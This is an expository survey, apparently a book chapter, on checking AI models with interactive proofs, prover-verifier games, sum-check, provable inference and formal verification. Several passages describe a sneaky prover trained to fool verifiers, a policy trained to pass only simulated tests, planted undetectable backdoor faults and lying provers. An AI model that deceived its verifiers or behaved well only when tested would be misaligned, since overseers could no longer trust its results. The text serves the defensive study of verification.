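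Canetti and colleagues reply that the guarantees often seem to hold even when both provers act strategically, as long as their goals are opposed. With one more query, the hospital can ask Birch at the end to name a false diagnosis among Arden's and check that one too. If the rewards for winning and for exposing the other side are large, and the penalties for provable lies are heavy, neither company has a reason to risk such a lie. They also point out that competing agents already act as the provers in a commercial system that uses a refereed protocol to check computations. This is evidence that incentives can work, but it is not a theorem, and anyone can recompute the answers in that system.

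The provers' interests are also not opposed on every claim. Suppose both models label a healthy patient as ill. Arden and Birch both want the hospital to believe she is ill, and if they both report it, the hospital sees no disagreement. It will still choose the better model, because an error shared by both models doesn't affect the comparison, but it will overestimate the accuracy of both. To learn how often the chosen model is wrong, the hospital needs its own spot checks or a prover who gains from exposing errors in either model. Two copies of one AI system pose a similar problem. They have the required equal ability, but may make the same mistake, and then neither will dispute the other's claim.

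Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. If the prover cannot break standard cryptography, the verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε judgments, perhaps a few hundred for ε = 0.01. They suggest making conclusions robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for every computation that relies on outside judgments, so some condition of this kind is necessary.

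## Experiments with trained provers and verifiers

The theorems so far assume an honest prover that can always carry out its part of the protocol. A neural network may answer correctly and still be unable to prove its answer. Researchers have therefore trained networks as provers, and in some studies as verifiers too, and measured how often the proofs succeed.

### Models that prove their own answers

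An audit certifies a model's average performance, so a student who gets the answer 42 from a language model that scores 90% on algebra tests still doesn't know whether 42 is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to prove each answer it gives.

A *self-proving* model receives an input, outputs an answer, and then responds to questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier is a program that people write for one task and prove sound by analysing its code. On every input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error, even if the prover has read the verifier's code.

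The guarantee about the model is weaker. Its *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If the verifiability is 0.96 and s is 0.01, the model is right on at least 95% of such inputs. An opponent who picks the inputs may find many on which the model cannot prove its answer. The verifier still accepts a wrong answer on those inputs with probability at most s.

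Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture on this work by Paradise (2026), uses 92 and 78 as an example. The model answers 2 and gives −11 and 13 as its proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78 and that −11·92 + 13·78 = 2. Every common divisor of 92 and 78 also divides this sum, so none can be larger than 2. No proof of a wrong answer can pass these checks, so the soundness error is zero.

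The first of the two training methods, *transcript learning*, needs an honest prover during training. This prover interacts with the verifier on many inputs, and the model learns to reproduce the prover's part of the exchanges that the verifier accepts. In the greatest common divisor task, Euclid's algorithm supplies the proofs.

When proofs are hard to find, a researcher can sometimes choose the proof first and then construct a question that it answers. For example, the prime factors of p − 1 help a verifier check that p is prime, but they are hard to find when p is large. The researcher can instead choose some primes, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Starting from 2, 3 and 7, this gives the prime 43 together with the factors of 42.

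The second method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, needs no recorded proofs. The model generates an answer and a proof, and the researchers run the verifier on them. If the verifier accepts, they adjust the weights to make that attempt more likely. Rejected attempts change nothing, so the model must already succeed some of the time when this training starts. Transcript learning can bring it to that point.

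The model in the experiment was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues trained it on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. Paradise gives these results:

| Training data | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
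| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

In the second row, the model gave a correct answer but no valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs, and a user relying on the verifier would have discarded those answers. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm. Reinforcement learning raised the verifiability of a weaker model from 40% to just under 80%, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

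The researchers also varied how many of Euclid's steps they included in the training data. Every model proved more answers than it could have by carrying out only the number of steps in its training data, so the models learned more than those steps.

The experiment shows that a small network can learn to write proofs, but the verifier could quickly find the divisor itself with Euclid's algorithm. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning can reach any target verifiability below 100%, provided some setting of the weights exceeds the target by a large enough margin. Their proof assumes that the training objective has a single peak, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Each task also needs its own verifier and trained model. Paradise lists as an open question whether one model could prove its answers to many verifiers.

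Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has since become common in the training of large language models. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues used *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* for the language model Tülu 3. Amit and colleagues describe this technique as an implementation of their own method. According to Paradise, the Tülu version with 8 billion parameters did better on two mathematics benchmarks and one instruction-following benchmark than a model trained with a common alternative. But Paradise notes that the verifiers in such work have rarely been provably sound. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the training rewards the model for producing them.

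### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks, nobody can write a verifier with a soundness proof. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the example of checking whether a program matches a plain-language description. This task has no exact specification, so the verifier has to learn from examples labelled with the correct verdict.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set up a game between two networks. The prover sends a message, and the verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier's objective is to decide correctly, which partly conflicts with the prover's objective. They tested the game only on small networks and simple problems.

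Their theory shows that it matters who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier does, it has to choose a rule that withstands any prover's best reply, and the equilibria of the game (where neither side gains by changing its strategy) are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. If the prover commits first, the verifier only needs a rule that works against that one prover, and an equilibrium need not be sound.

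Hammond and Adam-Day note that this result holds only under restrictions, such as a deterministic prover. They prove a similar result for a game with many messages in which each side's loss depends on the verifier's worst case. Training normally minimizes the average loss and is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

### Solutions that a smaller model can check

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, with a smaller model as the verifier. The training alternated between two steps:

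1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement learning to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with the model they started from and with one they trained only to get the right answer. The model trained only on answers was the most accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover's solutions remained easy to check, and its accuracy was between those of the other two models. Kirchner and colleagues call its loss of accuracy relative to the model trained only on answers a *legibility tax*.

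The training rewarded solutions that convinced a small model, but it also changed how well people could judge them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training also produces a model whose errors are harder for people to spot. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful systems to mislead a verifier could lead them to manipulate people too.

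Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem, which their training method requires to label solutions and reward the prover. They leave tasks without known answers to future work.

### Which protocols help a trained verifier most

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on the same tasks. The table lists the main protocols and the claims that a verifier with limited computing time could, in theory, check with each one if both sides played perfectly.

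| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims a verifier could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message (the 2021 game) | one | one message from the prover | those with a short written proof |
| Debate | two, arguing opposite sides | many messages | those a computer can decide with a moderate amount of memory |
| Neural interactive proof | one | many messages | the same as debate |
| Proof with two provers | two with the same goal, unable to communicate | many messages | some whose written proofs would be exponentially long |

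In the last protocol, the verifier can ask one prover about the other's answers and look for contradictions.

The first task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points were identical except for their point labels. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier's design so that it could not solve the task alone. The verifier learned to classify the networks almost perfectly when it exchanged many messages with one prover, but the other protocols did not improve its performance.

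They attribute this to the task, in which the verifier can choose a random point in one network and ask the prover to find a similar point in the other. The verifier cannot ask anything in the single-message game, and this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The result is therefore little evidence of how the protocols would rank on other problems.

The second task was to check Python programs against descriptions of what they should do. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human-written solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one, changing a median of seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. The baseline was a verifier trained without a prover.

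Every protocol improved on the baseline's accuracy. The neural interactive proof and its two-prover version improved the most, by around 11%. To measure the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day tested the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it got wrong every time. On this measure, most protocols did considerably better than the verifier alone, and the two-prover version did best.

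The lone verifier was a weaker baseline than it needed to be. It rejected too many programs from the start, and the researchers made this worse by training the models only on exchanges in which the verifier had decided correctly. When they replaced some verdicts with the correct ones during training, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' averages changed little. The 11% therefore overstates how much interaction adds to average accuracy. The change also improved the worst-case results of every protocol, and debate now did particularly well.

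Hammond and Adam-Day also cite two comparisons from 2024 that used language models. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped a judge more than a single adviser did, but gave only a limited benefit over the judge working alone. They suspected this was because they had not trained their models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to debate made the judge more accurate, whereas training a single adviser did not.

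### What a trained verifier guarantees

The verifier for greatest common divisors rejects every wrong answer from any prover because of a fact about arithmetic. The only evidence that a trained verifier is sound is its performance with the provers it has been run with. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers from the same model family. In their experiments, they relax this further, requiring only a low error rate against attacks that a limited search can find.

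Suppose a trained verifier correctly rejects 3,000 wrong solutions from one sneaky prover. By the earlier calculation, it accepts at most about one in a thousand of that prover's wrong solutions, with 95% confidence. Another prover will write different wrong solutions, and the verifier might accept most of them. Training against more provers helps. Kirchner and colleagues found that their verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, even by kinds of attack they had not trained on. But a new prover may still find a weakness in a verifier trained against many others.

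A fixed verifier avoids this problem only when a program can check the answer. A program cannot check a diagnosis, so the buyer of a diagnostic model could not require it to be self-proving.

More recent work on language models also distinguishes test results from proofs. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier is an existing language model with no further training. Such a verifier may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones when it is near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore does not claim formal soundness and only tests whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. When the verifier is a person, the guarantees depend on an assumption by Zhang and Sedoc (2025) that the person can confirm valid answers and spot errors before tiring. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calls this an idealization.

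### Protocols for claims about a whole model

All these experiments concern proofs of single answers. In PAC verification and in audits with the owner's help, the prover makes a claim about a whole model, and the main results are theorems. In a March 2026 lecture, Shafer lists later results on verification, including extensions to quantum learning and to equilibria in games, but mentions no implementation on a real model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since the lecture has just eight slides.

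An implementation would test the assumptions behind the theorems. Couteau and colleagues assume that the verifier can draw fresh, independent cases from the distribution, but acknowledge that this is very difficult to guarantee when collecting real data. They also cite reports of owners who fitted their models to a biased evaluation set and got scores that did not carry over to other data. A trial with a real owner could also measure how often the two sides' judges disagree.

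## From most situations to every situation

A certificate that bounds how often a model deviates still allows some deviations, however small the bound is. An opponent who chooses the situation needs only one, such as the reference number that makes the agent withdraw an accepted offer. Further testing may not help, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some models deviate on rare inputs that no efficient test can find.

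A guarantee for every situation requires information that random tests don't use, such as a known pattern in the correct answers or the exact sequence of operations the policy carries out.

### Correcting errors without finding them

Around 1990, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is right on most inputs, without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Their method, self-correction, is the one we used earlier to find the right value of a parity at any input. It works for every *linear* function, meaning one with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

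For example, suppose a program f is meant to multiply whole numbers from 0 to 100 by 7, with all arithmetic done modulo 101, so that 100 + 1 is 0. It is correct on every input except 17, where it outputs 0 instead of 18. To get the right value at 17, a user picks a random number r and computes f(17 + r) − f(r). With r = 40, this is f(57) − f(40) = 96 − 78 = 18. The answer is wrong only if r is 0 or 17, because only those choices require evaluating f at 17.

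In general, if f agrees with a linear function on all but 1% of inputs, each of the two random look-ups is wrong with probability at most 1%, so their difference is right at least 98% of the time, as with parities. If the user makes five tries and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only if at least three tries fail, which happens less than once in 10,000 times.

This holds for every x, including one an opponent picks, as long as the opponent cannot influence or predict r. But the user has to use the corrected answers, because f itself is still wrong at 17.

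The user also needs evidence that f is close to a linear function. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld test this by picking random inputs x and y and checking whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). For functions of bits with a yes-or-no output, the linear functions are the parities, and the share of pairs that pass is one half plus half the sum of the cubes of f's Fourier coefficients. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes is at most the largest coefficient. If 99% of pairs pass, the largest coefficient is at least 0.98, so f agrees with some parity on at least 99% of inputs. By the earlier rule for tests without failures, 300 random pairs that all pass are enough to conclude that f is this close to a parity with 95% confidence.

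Polynomials have a similar structure. If f is a polynomial of degree 2 in arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 3, then

f(x) = 3·f(x + r) − 3·f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

for every r. Each of the three inputs on the right is uniformly random by itself, so with 1% of faulty inputs the formula is right at least 97% of the time. Higher degrees need more points.

In all these cases, the value at one input follows from the values at random inputs, a relation called a *random self-reduction*. According to *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), a hard problem like deciding whether a formula can be true is unlikely to have one. Policies generally lack one too. In a negotiation, the right reply to one offer does not follow from the right replies to two random offers, and adding random bits to the negotiation record usually produces a record that could never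 occur.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan used the idea to clean models in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They assume that the model's supplier may have planted a fault that nobody can detect, and they remove its effect without looking for it. Their method requires structure in the correct labels, which the supplier does not control. The cleaning procedure only has to run the model, so it also works when the weights are secret.

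One of their methods applies if the correct labels are close to a function with a few large Fourier coefficients. It builds a new model from the large coefficients of the old one. Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, so a fault that affects one input in a million can change it by at most two millionths. If the new model adds up four parities, the fault shifts its output by at most eight millionths, even on the inputs that triggered the fault in the old model. Their other methods correct one input at a time, for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers.

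The assumption about the labels is hard to justify for a diagnostic model or a negotiating agent. Cleaning also removes legitimate rare exceptions. If one reference number belongs to a customer with a special contract, a method that removes rare deviations will treat that customer like everyone else.

### Counting the exceptions exactly

Two opposed provers can establish the exact number of inputs on which two models differ, as long as one is honest. The *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, gives an exact total with a single prover who may lie. It requires the verifier to have the function as a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. The firm with the disclosed policy can write this circuit because it has the weights and architecture.

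Suppose that a situation consists of three yes-or-no facts: the firm's offer has been accepted (x₁), the reference number is the unusual one (x₂), and a manager is watching (x₃). The agent withdraws the offer if the first two facts hold and the third does not. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁·x₂·(1 − x₃)

equals 1 in situations where the agent breaks the rule and 0 in all others. The number of violations is the sum of g over all eight situations, which is 1. The company claims that it is 0.

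The two sides calculate modulo 101 and settle one fact per round:

1. The company replaces the first unsettled fact with a variable X, adds up g over all settings of the later facts, and sends the resulting polynomial in X.
2. The firm checks that the values of this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the current claim.
3. The firm draws a random number from 0 to 100 and puts it in place of X. The value of the polynomial there becomes the new claim.

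After the last round, the firm evaluates g at the three numbers it has drawn and compares the result with the final claim. Suppose the company sends the constant 0 in every round, which always passes the check in step 2.

| Round | Correct polynomial | Company sends | Firm draws | Correct value | Company's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5X | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100·(1 − X) | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

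The firm computes g(5, 20, 7) = 5·20·(1 − 7), which is 6 modulo 101. The company's final claim is 0, so the firm rejects.

The company cannot send the correct polynomial in the first round, because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the true total of 1, not the total the company claimed. Any polynomial it sends instead is a different straight line, since g has degree 1 in each fact, and two different lines meet in at most one point. The firm's random number lands on that point with probability at most 1/101. If it doesn't, the new claim is also false, and the company has the same problem in the next round. Over three rounds, the company avoids detection with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%, whatever it sends.

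The firm can announce each number immediately after drawing it, but the company must send its polynomial first. If the company knew that the first number would be 5, it could send 46X + 78. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 78 and 23, which add up to 0 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is correct. The company could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol and pass.

A larger prime makes the error smaller. The prime must also exceed the number of situations, otherwise some nonzero counts would look like zero, as 101 violations would modulo 101. With 40 facts and a prime of about 100 bits, a lie has a negligible chance of succeeding, and the firm still has only 40 short messages to check. If the firm accepts, it can be almost certain that no situation breaks the rule, leaving no exceptions for an opponent to exploit.

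The firm could not do the final check by running the policy. Each fact in a situation is either 0 or 1, so 5, 20 and 7 do not describe a situation, and only the formula has a value there. That value depends on every entry in the table of violations. In the example, the single violation contributes 6 to it, whereas a firm that only ran the policy would have to try the one situation where the violation occurs to notice it.

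The company, by contrast, has to add up g over all the situations. With 40 facts that is about a trillion evaluations, and with 100 facts about 10³⁰. If 3SAT takes exponential time, no shortcut can avoid this work for every policy, for the reason Canetti and colleagues gave for their provers.

Sum-check also led to the much more general result that every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof (*iSMC*, 2026). One such problem is *model checking*, which determines whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. *iSMC* is a model checker whose verdicts a user can verify interactively. For a small enough negotiating agent, a proof of this kind could cover whole sequences of offers and replies instead of single decisions.

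### Every item on a finite list

If the policy is a deep network, the messages in sum-check can become too long to send. Their length grows with the degree of the polynomial, and each layer of multiplications can double that degree, so a circuit with 40 such layers can have a degree of about a trillion. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum avoided this problem with a protocol that applies sum-check to one layer at a time.

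The company claims that a circuit produces a certain output from a certain input. Each value in the output layer is a sum or product of two values in the layer below. The protocol writes the output as a sum over all pairs of gates in that layer, in which only connected pairs count. Sum-check reduces the claim about this sum to a claim about the lower layer at random points, and the parties repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input. The firm knows the input, so it can check the last claim itself.

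Here the sum is over the gates of the circuit rather than all possible situations. For a circuit with S gates, L layers, n inputs and a regular pattern of connections, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, give the prover's running time as polynomial in S and the verifier's as n times a polynomial in L and log S. Later work reduced the prover's running time. A circuit with 100 layers and a trillion gates takes about 8,000 rounds, and with a prime of about 61 bits, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is below one in 10¹⁴.

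If the firm and the company agree on a list of 10,000 negotiations that must never go wrong, they can build one circuit that runs the policy on all of them and counts the violations. A proof that the count is 0 covers every item. With spot checks, if only one mark were false, the firm would have to recheck 9,500 items to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The circuit consists of 10,000 copies of the policy side by side, so it is hardly deeper than one copy. The company runs the policy once per item and does extra work to produce the proof. The firm must go through the list and the weights once, because both are inputs to the circuit, but does not have to run the policy 10,000 times. The same construction works for a list of all 2ⁿ situations, which a short formula can generate. This avoids the problem of high degree, but the company's work again grows as 2ⁿ.

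These savings matter only if the proofs are practical to produce. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply. It uses short cryptographic proofs, which are sound only against provers who cannot break the cryptography. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports measurements for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token, the unit of text the model processes.

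| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | about 39 minutes |
| Proving, on one H100 graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof, for 1,024 tokens | about 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof, with 24 processor threads | about 17 seconds |
| Processor time compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times as much |

At these rates, generating separate proofs for 10,000 situations of 1,024 tokens each would take one processor about 26 hours, and the proofs would fill 188 GB. The firm would need about 47 hours to check them on one machine. Running the model on the same text without proofs would take about 22 minutes of processor time, so a firm that has the weights and the hardware would do better to run the model itself. The proofs are useful to someone who has neither, such as the customer of a hosted model. That customer would need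 only the proofs and a 6.5 MB commitment to the weights.

Progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, or about 51 seconds per token. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and many negotiations are longer. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks each token deterministically, so a service that uses floating-point arithmetic or random sampling may give a different reply.

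The software could also contain errors. Anthropic's team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. The fast verifier for everyday use agreed with it on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

### Proofs about rounded numbers

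The choice between whole-number and floating-point arithmetic affects how strict the firm's check can be. Modulo 101, two different lines agree in at most one point, so the firm sees a clear mismatch at every other point. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes even an honest company's results slightly off, so the firm has to accept small mismatches.

Suppose the firm in the sum-check example used real numbers and drew its random values between 0 and 1. If the company always sent the constant 0, the first error would be r₁, the next r₁·r₂, and so on. After 30 rounds, the typical error would be about 10⁻¹³, which the firm could easily mistake for rounding, so the company would not need to hit the one lucky point.

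Das and colleagues prevent this by choosing every random value from the complex numbers of absolute value 1, because multiplying by such a number does not shrink an error. They also set the permitted error for each step by working backward from the final check of the input. A wrong output then very probably leaves an error at every later step that is larger than the verifier allows. Their protocol accepts an output within some distance Δ₀ of the exact result and rejects one that is more than a larger distance Δ away. They believe it is the first such proof in which both sides compute approximately and the honest prover is efficient.

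The protocol needs very precise numbers. The upper bound on the number of bits required grows roughly with the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of gates. For 100 layers and a trillion gates, this is about 4,000 bits before constant factors, while neural networks usually use 32 bits or fewer. The true requirement may be lower. For now, a proof about a deployed network will more likely concern a version with whole-number weights, which the owner would have to deploy for the proof to apply.

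### Formal verifiers for neural networks

A claim about every price between 0 and 1 cannot be proved by checking a list of prices one at a time. Programs called formal verifiers can prove such claims by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to bound.

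Take a network with the output

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x),

and the claim that y is never more than 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. Each unit is at most 0.5, so bounding the units separately shows only that y is at most 1. The verifier therefore splits the range. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit is off and y = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If x is less than 0.5, the first unit is off and y = 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The two cases together prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

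With k units that could be either on or off, there may be 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers rule out most of them early by finding rough bounds that settle the claim, but no method is likely to be fast on every network. ReLU units can act as logic gates, because for bits a and b, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − a is the opposite of a. A network can therefore compute any 3SAT formula. A verifier that could always decide whether some setting of the bits makes the output 1 would also solve 3SAT, so the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

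If the verifier finds an input that breaks the claim, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. If it reports that no such input exists, an outsider has to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program, unless it writes out its reasoning. Some verifiers list the cases and, for each one, the inequalities that add up to the desired bound, so that a much simpler program can check the proof. In the example, the first case needs only y = x − 0.5 and x ≤ 1. The list can be enormous for a hard claim, and the simple program has to read all of it. The firm could instead ask the company for a proof of computation showing that the simple program accepted the list.

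In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied an early verifier of this kind, Reluplex, to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. The field has since set up a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organizers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalize their settings before the final tests became public.

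The number of weights is a poor guide to what these tools can handle. A claim about tiny changes to one image may leave nearly every unit of a large network in a fixed state, whereas a claim about all possible inputs can leave most units of a small network undecided. In a single run, every unit has one known state, so a proof of computation can handle a model with 400 billion parameters, while deciding a claim about all inputs to a much smaller network may be infeasible.

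Formal verification also requires a claim expressed in numbers. "The agent accepts no offer below 40, whatever the delivery date" is such a claim if price and date are inputs to the network. If the agent reads and writes free text, the firm would first have to define which strings count as withdrawing an accepted offer.

### Are a model's probabilities consistent?

So far, each violation has been a single situation in which the policy does something wrong. Some faults appear only when one compares several answers. Suppose a model for the firm's sales team predicts whether a customer will pay late from the customer's region, and can also predict the region from the payment record:

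| Given | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the customer is in the north | pays late | 0.5 |
| the customer is in the south | pays late | 0.5 |
| the customer paid late | is in the north | 0.8 |
| the customer paid on time | is in the north | 0.5 |

Each answer is plausible by itself. But late payment is unrelated to region in the first two rows and related to it in the last two, so no population of customers can produce all four numbers. Two sets of conditional probabilities are *compatible* if both agree with a single joint distribution, which here gives the probability of every combination of region and payment.

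Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies how hard it is to decide whether conditional distributions are compatible when circuits compute their probabilities, as in a neural network. If none of the probabilities is zero, any incompatibility appears in some set of two x-values and two y-values. The check multiplies four conditional probabilities around the square in one direction and four in the other, and the two products must be equal. In the example, they are 0.5·0.5·0.5·0.2 = 0.025 and 0.8·0.5·0.5·0.5 = 0.1, so the distributions are incompatible.

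One such square proves that the model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent requires ruling out every square. Emerson proves that the general problem is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. He builds a model whose probabilities are uniform except at the settings that make the formula false. If there is only one such setting, the inconsistency is as hard to find as the agent's reference number.

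If some probabilities are zero, the problem is even harder. Emerson gives an example with three x-values and three y-values in which every square passes the check but a six-step loop fails. In larger models, the loops can be far longer. This version is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and all of those have interactive proofs.

Paradise, Richardson, Bengio and Goldwasser (2026) designed a proof for this purpose in *How to verify probabilistic consistency of predictive models*. Couteau and colleagues describe it as an interactive version of a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a long written proof that the verifier checks by reading only a few places. The verifier has the model's circuits, runs in polynomial time, and checks that the stated probabilities approximately fit some joint distribution.

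The prover could not always send a simpler message, such as a circuit for the joint distribution itself. Emerson shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that some compatible models have a joint distribution that no circuit of reasonable size can compute.

A model can be consistent and still be inaccurate. If it gave a probability of 0.5 in all four rows of the table, it would pass the consistency check, even if nine in ten of the firm's northern customers paid late. The check requires only that some joint distribution fit the model's probabilities, and that distribution need not describe the firm's real customers. To find out whether the probabilities match what customers do, the firm needs a calibration audit with samples of real customers.

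## What could be certified about a disclosed policy

Suppose the company with the negotiating agent sells machine parts, and the firm wants to buy one. The part costs the company $60 to make and is worth $100 to the firm, so a sale creates a surplus of $40, which the price divides between them. The company discloses the agent's policy and claims that the agent rejects every offer that gives the company less than 40% of the surplus, which here means every price below $76.

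If the firm believes the claim, it has no reason to offer less than $76. But the claim may be a bluff. The agent might accept $66 once the firm has refused three times to pay more and only an hour remains, in which case the firm could have saved $10.

The word "every" in this claim can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. No published study appears to check such a commitment with interactive proofs, so the figures in the table are new calculations from theorems, mainly by Couteau and colleagues, about other cases. The figures assume 95% confidence. A *low offer* is one below the 40% line, and a *violation* is a low offer that the agent accepts.

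| Claim | Method | What the firm needs | Cost | What an opponent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 low offers from an agreed generator | random tests | the policy, the generator and a scoring program | firm: 3,000 runs; company: nothing | situations that the generator rarely or never produces |
| The agent accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 low offers in real negotiations | random tests on recorded negotiations | the policy and records that the company did not select | firm: 150,000 records and 3,000 runs, if 2% of records contain a low offer; company: nothing | tactics that past opponents seldom used |
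| The agent accepts no low offer on a list of a million situations | running the whole list, or a proof of the computation | the policy and enough hardware, or a commitment to the weights | firm: a million runs, or checking the proof; company: nothing, or producing the proof | every situation that is not on the list |
| The agent accepts no low offer in any situation | sum-check, a formal verifier, or a fixed rule that overrides the model | the policy as a circuit or program | sum-check with 40 yes-or-no facts: 40 short messages for the firm to check, a trillion evaluations for the company | nothing, if the inputs include everything the agent sees |

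### Simulated negotiations

The generator invents a negotiation, including the cost, the value and the earlier messages, and ends it with a low offer, so every run tests the claim. If the agent rejects all 3,000 offers, the firm can conclude that the agent accepts fewer than one in a thousand such offers.

The company's help matters little here. Suppose the company admits that the agent accepts 1% of low offers by mistake, and the firm wants to detect whether the true rate is 2%. The firm can tell these rates apart with about 1,700 runs of its own, and spot checks would reduce this to about 600. Help matters more when the rate is near one half, where chance affects the results most, or when a person has to score each answer.

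The choice of generator matters more. If the company knows the generator while it trains the policy, it can teach the policy to recognize simulated negotiations, for example by their invented company names, and to reject low offers only in those. All 3,000 tests would then pass. Couteau and colleagues' bound on the difference between generated and real cases does not help, because two distributions that a policy can tell apart perfectly are at a distance of 1. The firm can make this harder by choosing the generator after the company has committed to the policy.

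An opponent can still exploit an agent's policy when its certified rate is accurate. Suppose the agent chooses its replies partly at random and accepts any low offer with probability 1 in 1,000. If an opponent repeats the same low offer 1,000 times, there is a 63% chance that the agent accepts it at least once.

### Real negotiations

To test the claim on real negotiations, the firm needs records of them. Because the policy is disclosed, the firm can run it on the recorded situations itself, so the records can come from negotiations that other agents conducted. But if only 2% of the records contain a low offer, the firm has to collect 150,000 records to get 3,000 tests. The company's help can't reduce that number much, as with other claims that something almost never happens.

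The more people believe that the agent rejects low offers, the fewer low offers they make, which leaves less evidence to test the claim. If everyone believed it, no one would make a low offer, and the violation rate over all negotiations would be zero even for an agent that would accept any price above cost. The firm should therefore check how many of the recorded situations contained a low offer before it relies on a low violation rate.

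### A million listed situations

The two sides could instead agree on a list of situations, such as every combination of 40 low prices, 25 deadlines, 10 products and 100 earlier exchanges. The firm can then run the policy on all one million of them. This takes very little computation for a small network. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it would take about 36 hours of processor time, based on the FlashProve figures.

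A firm without the hardware could ask the company for proofs, but checking a million of them on one machine at FlashProve's speed would take about 197 days. Spot checks would probably miss a single violation.

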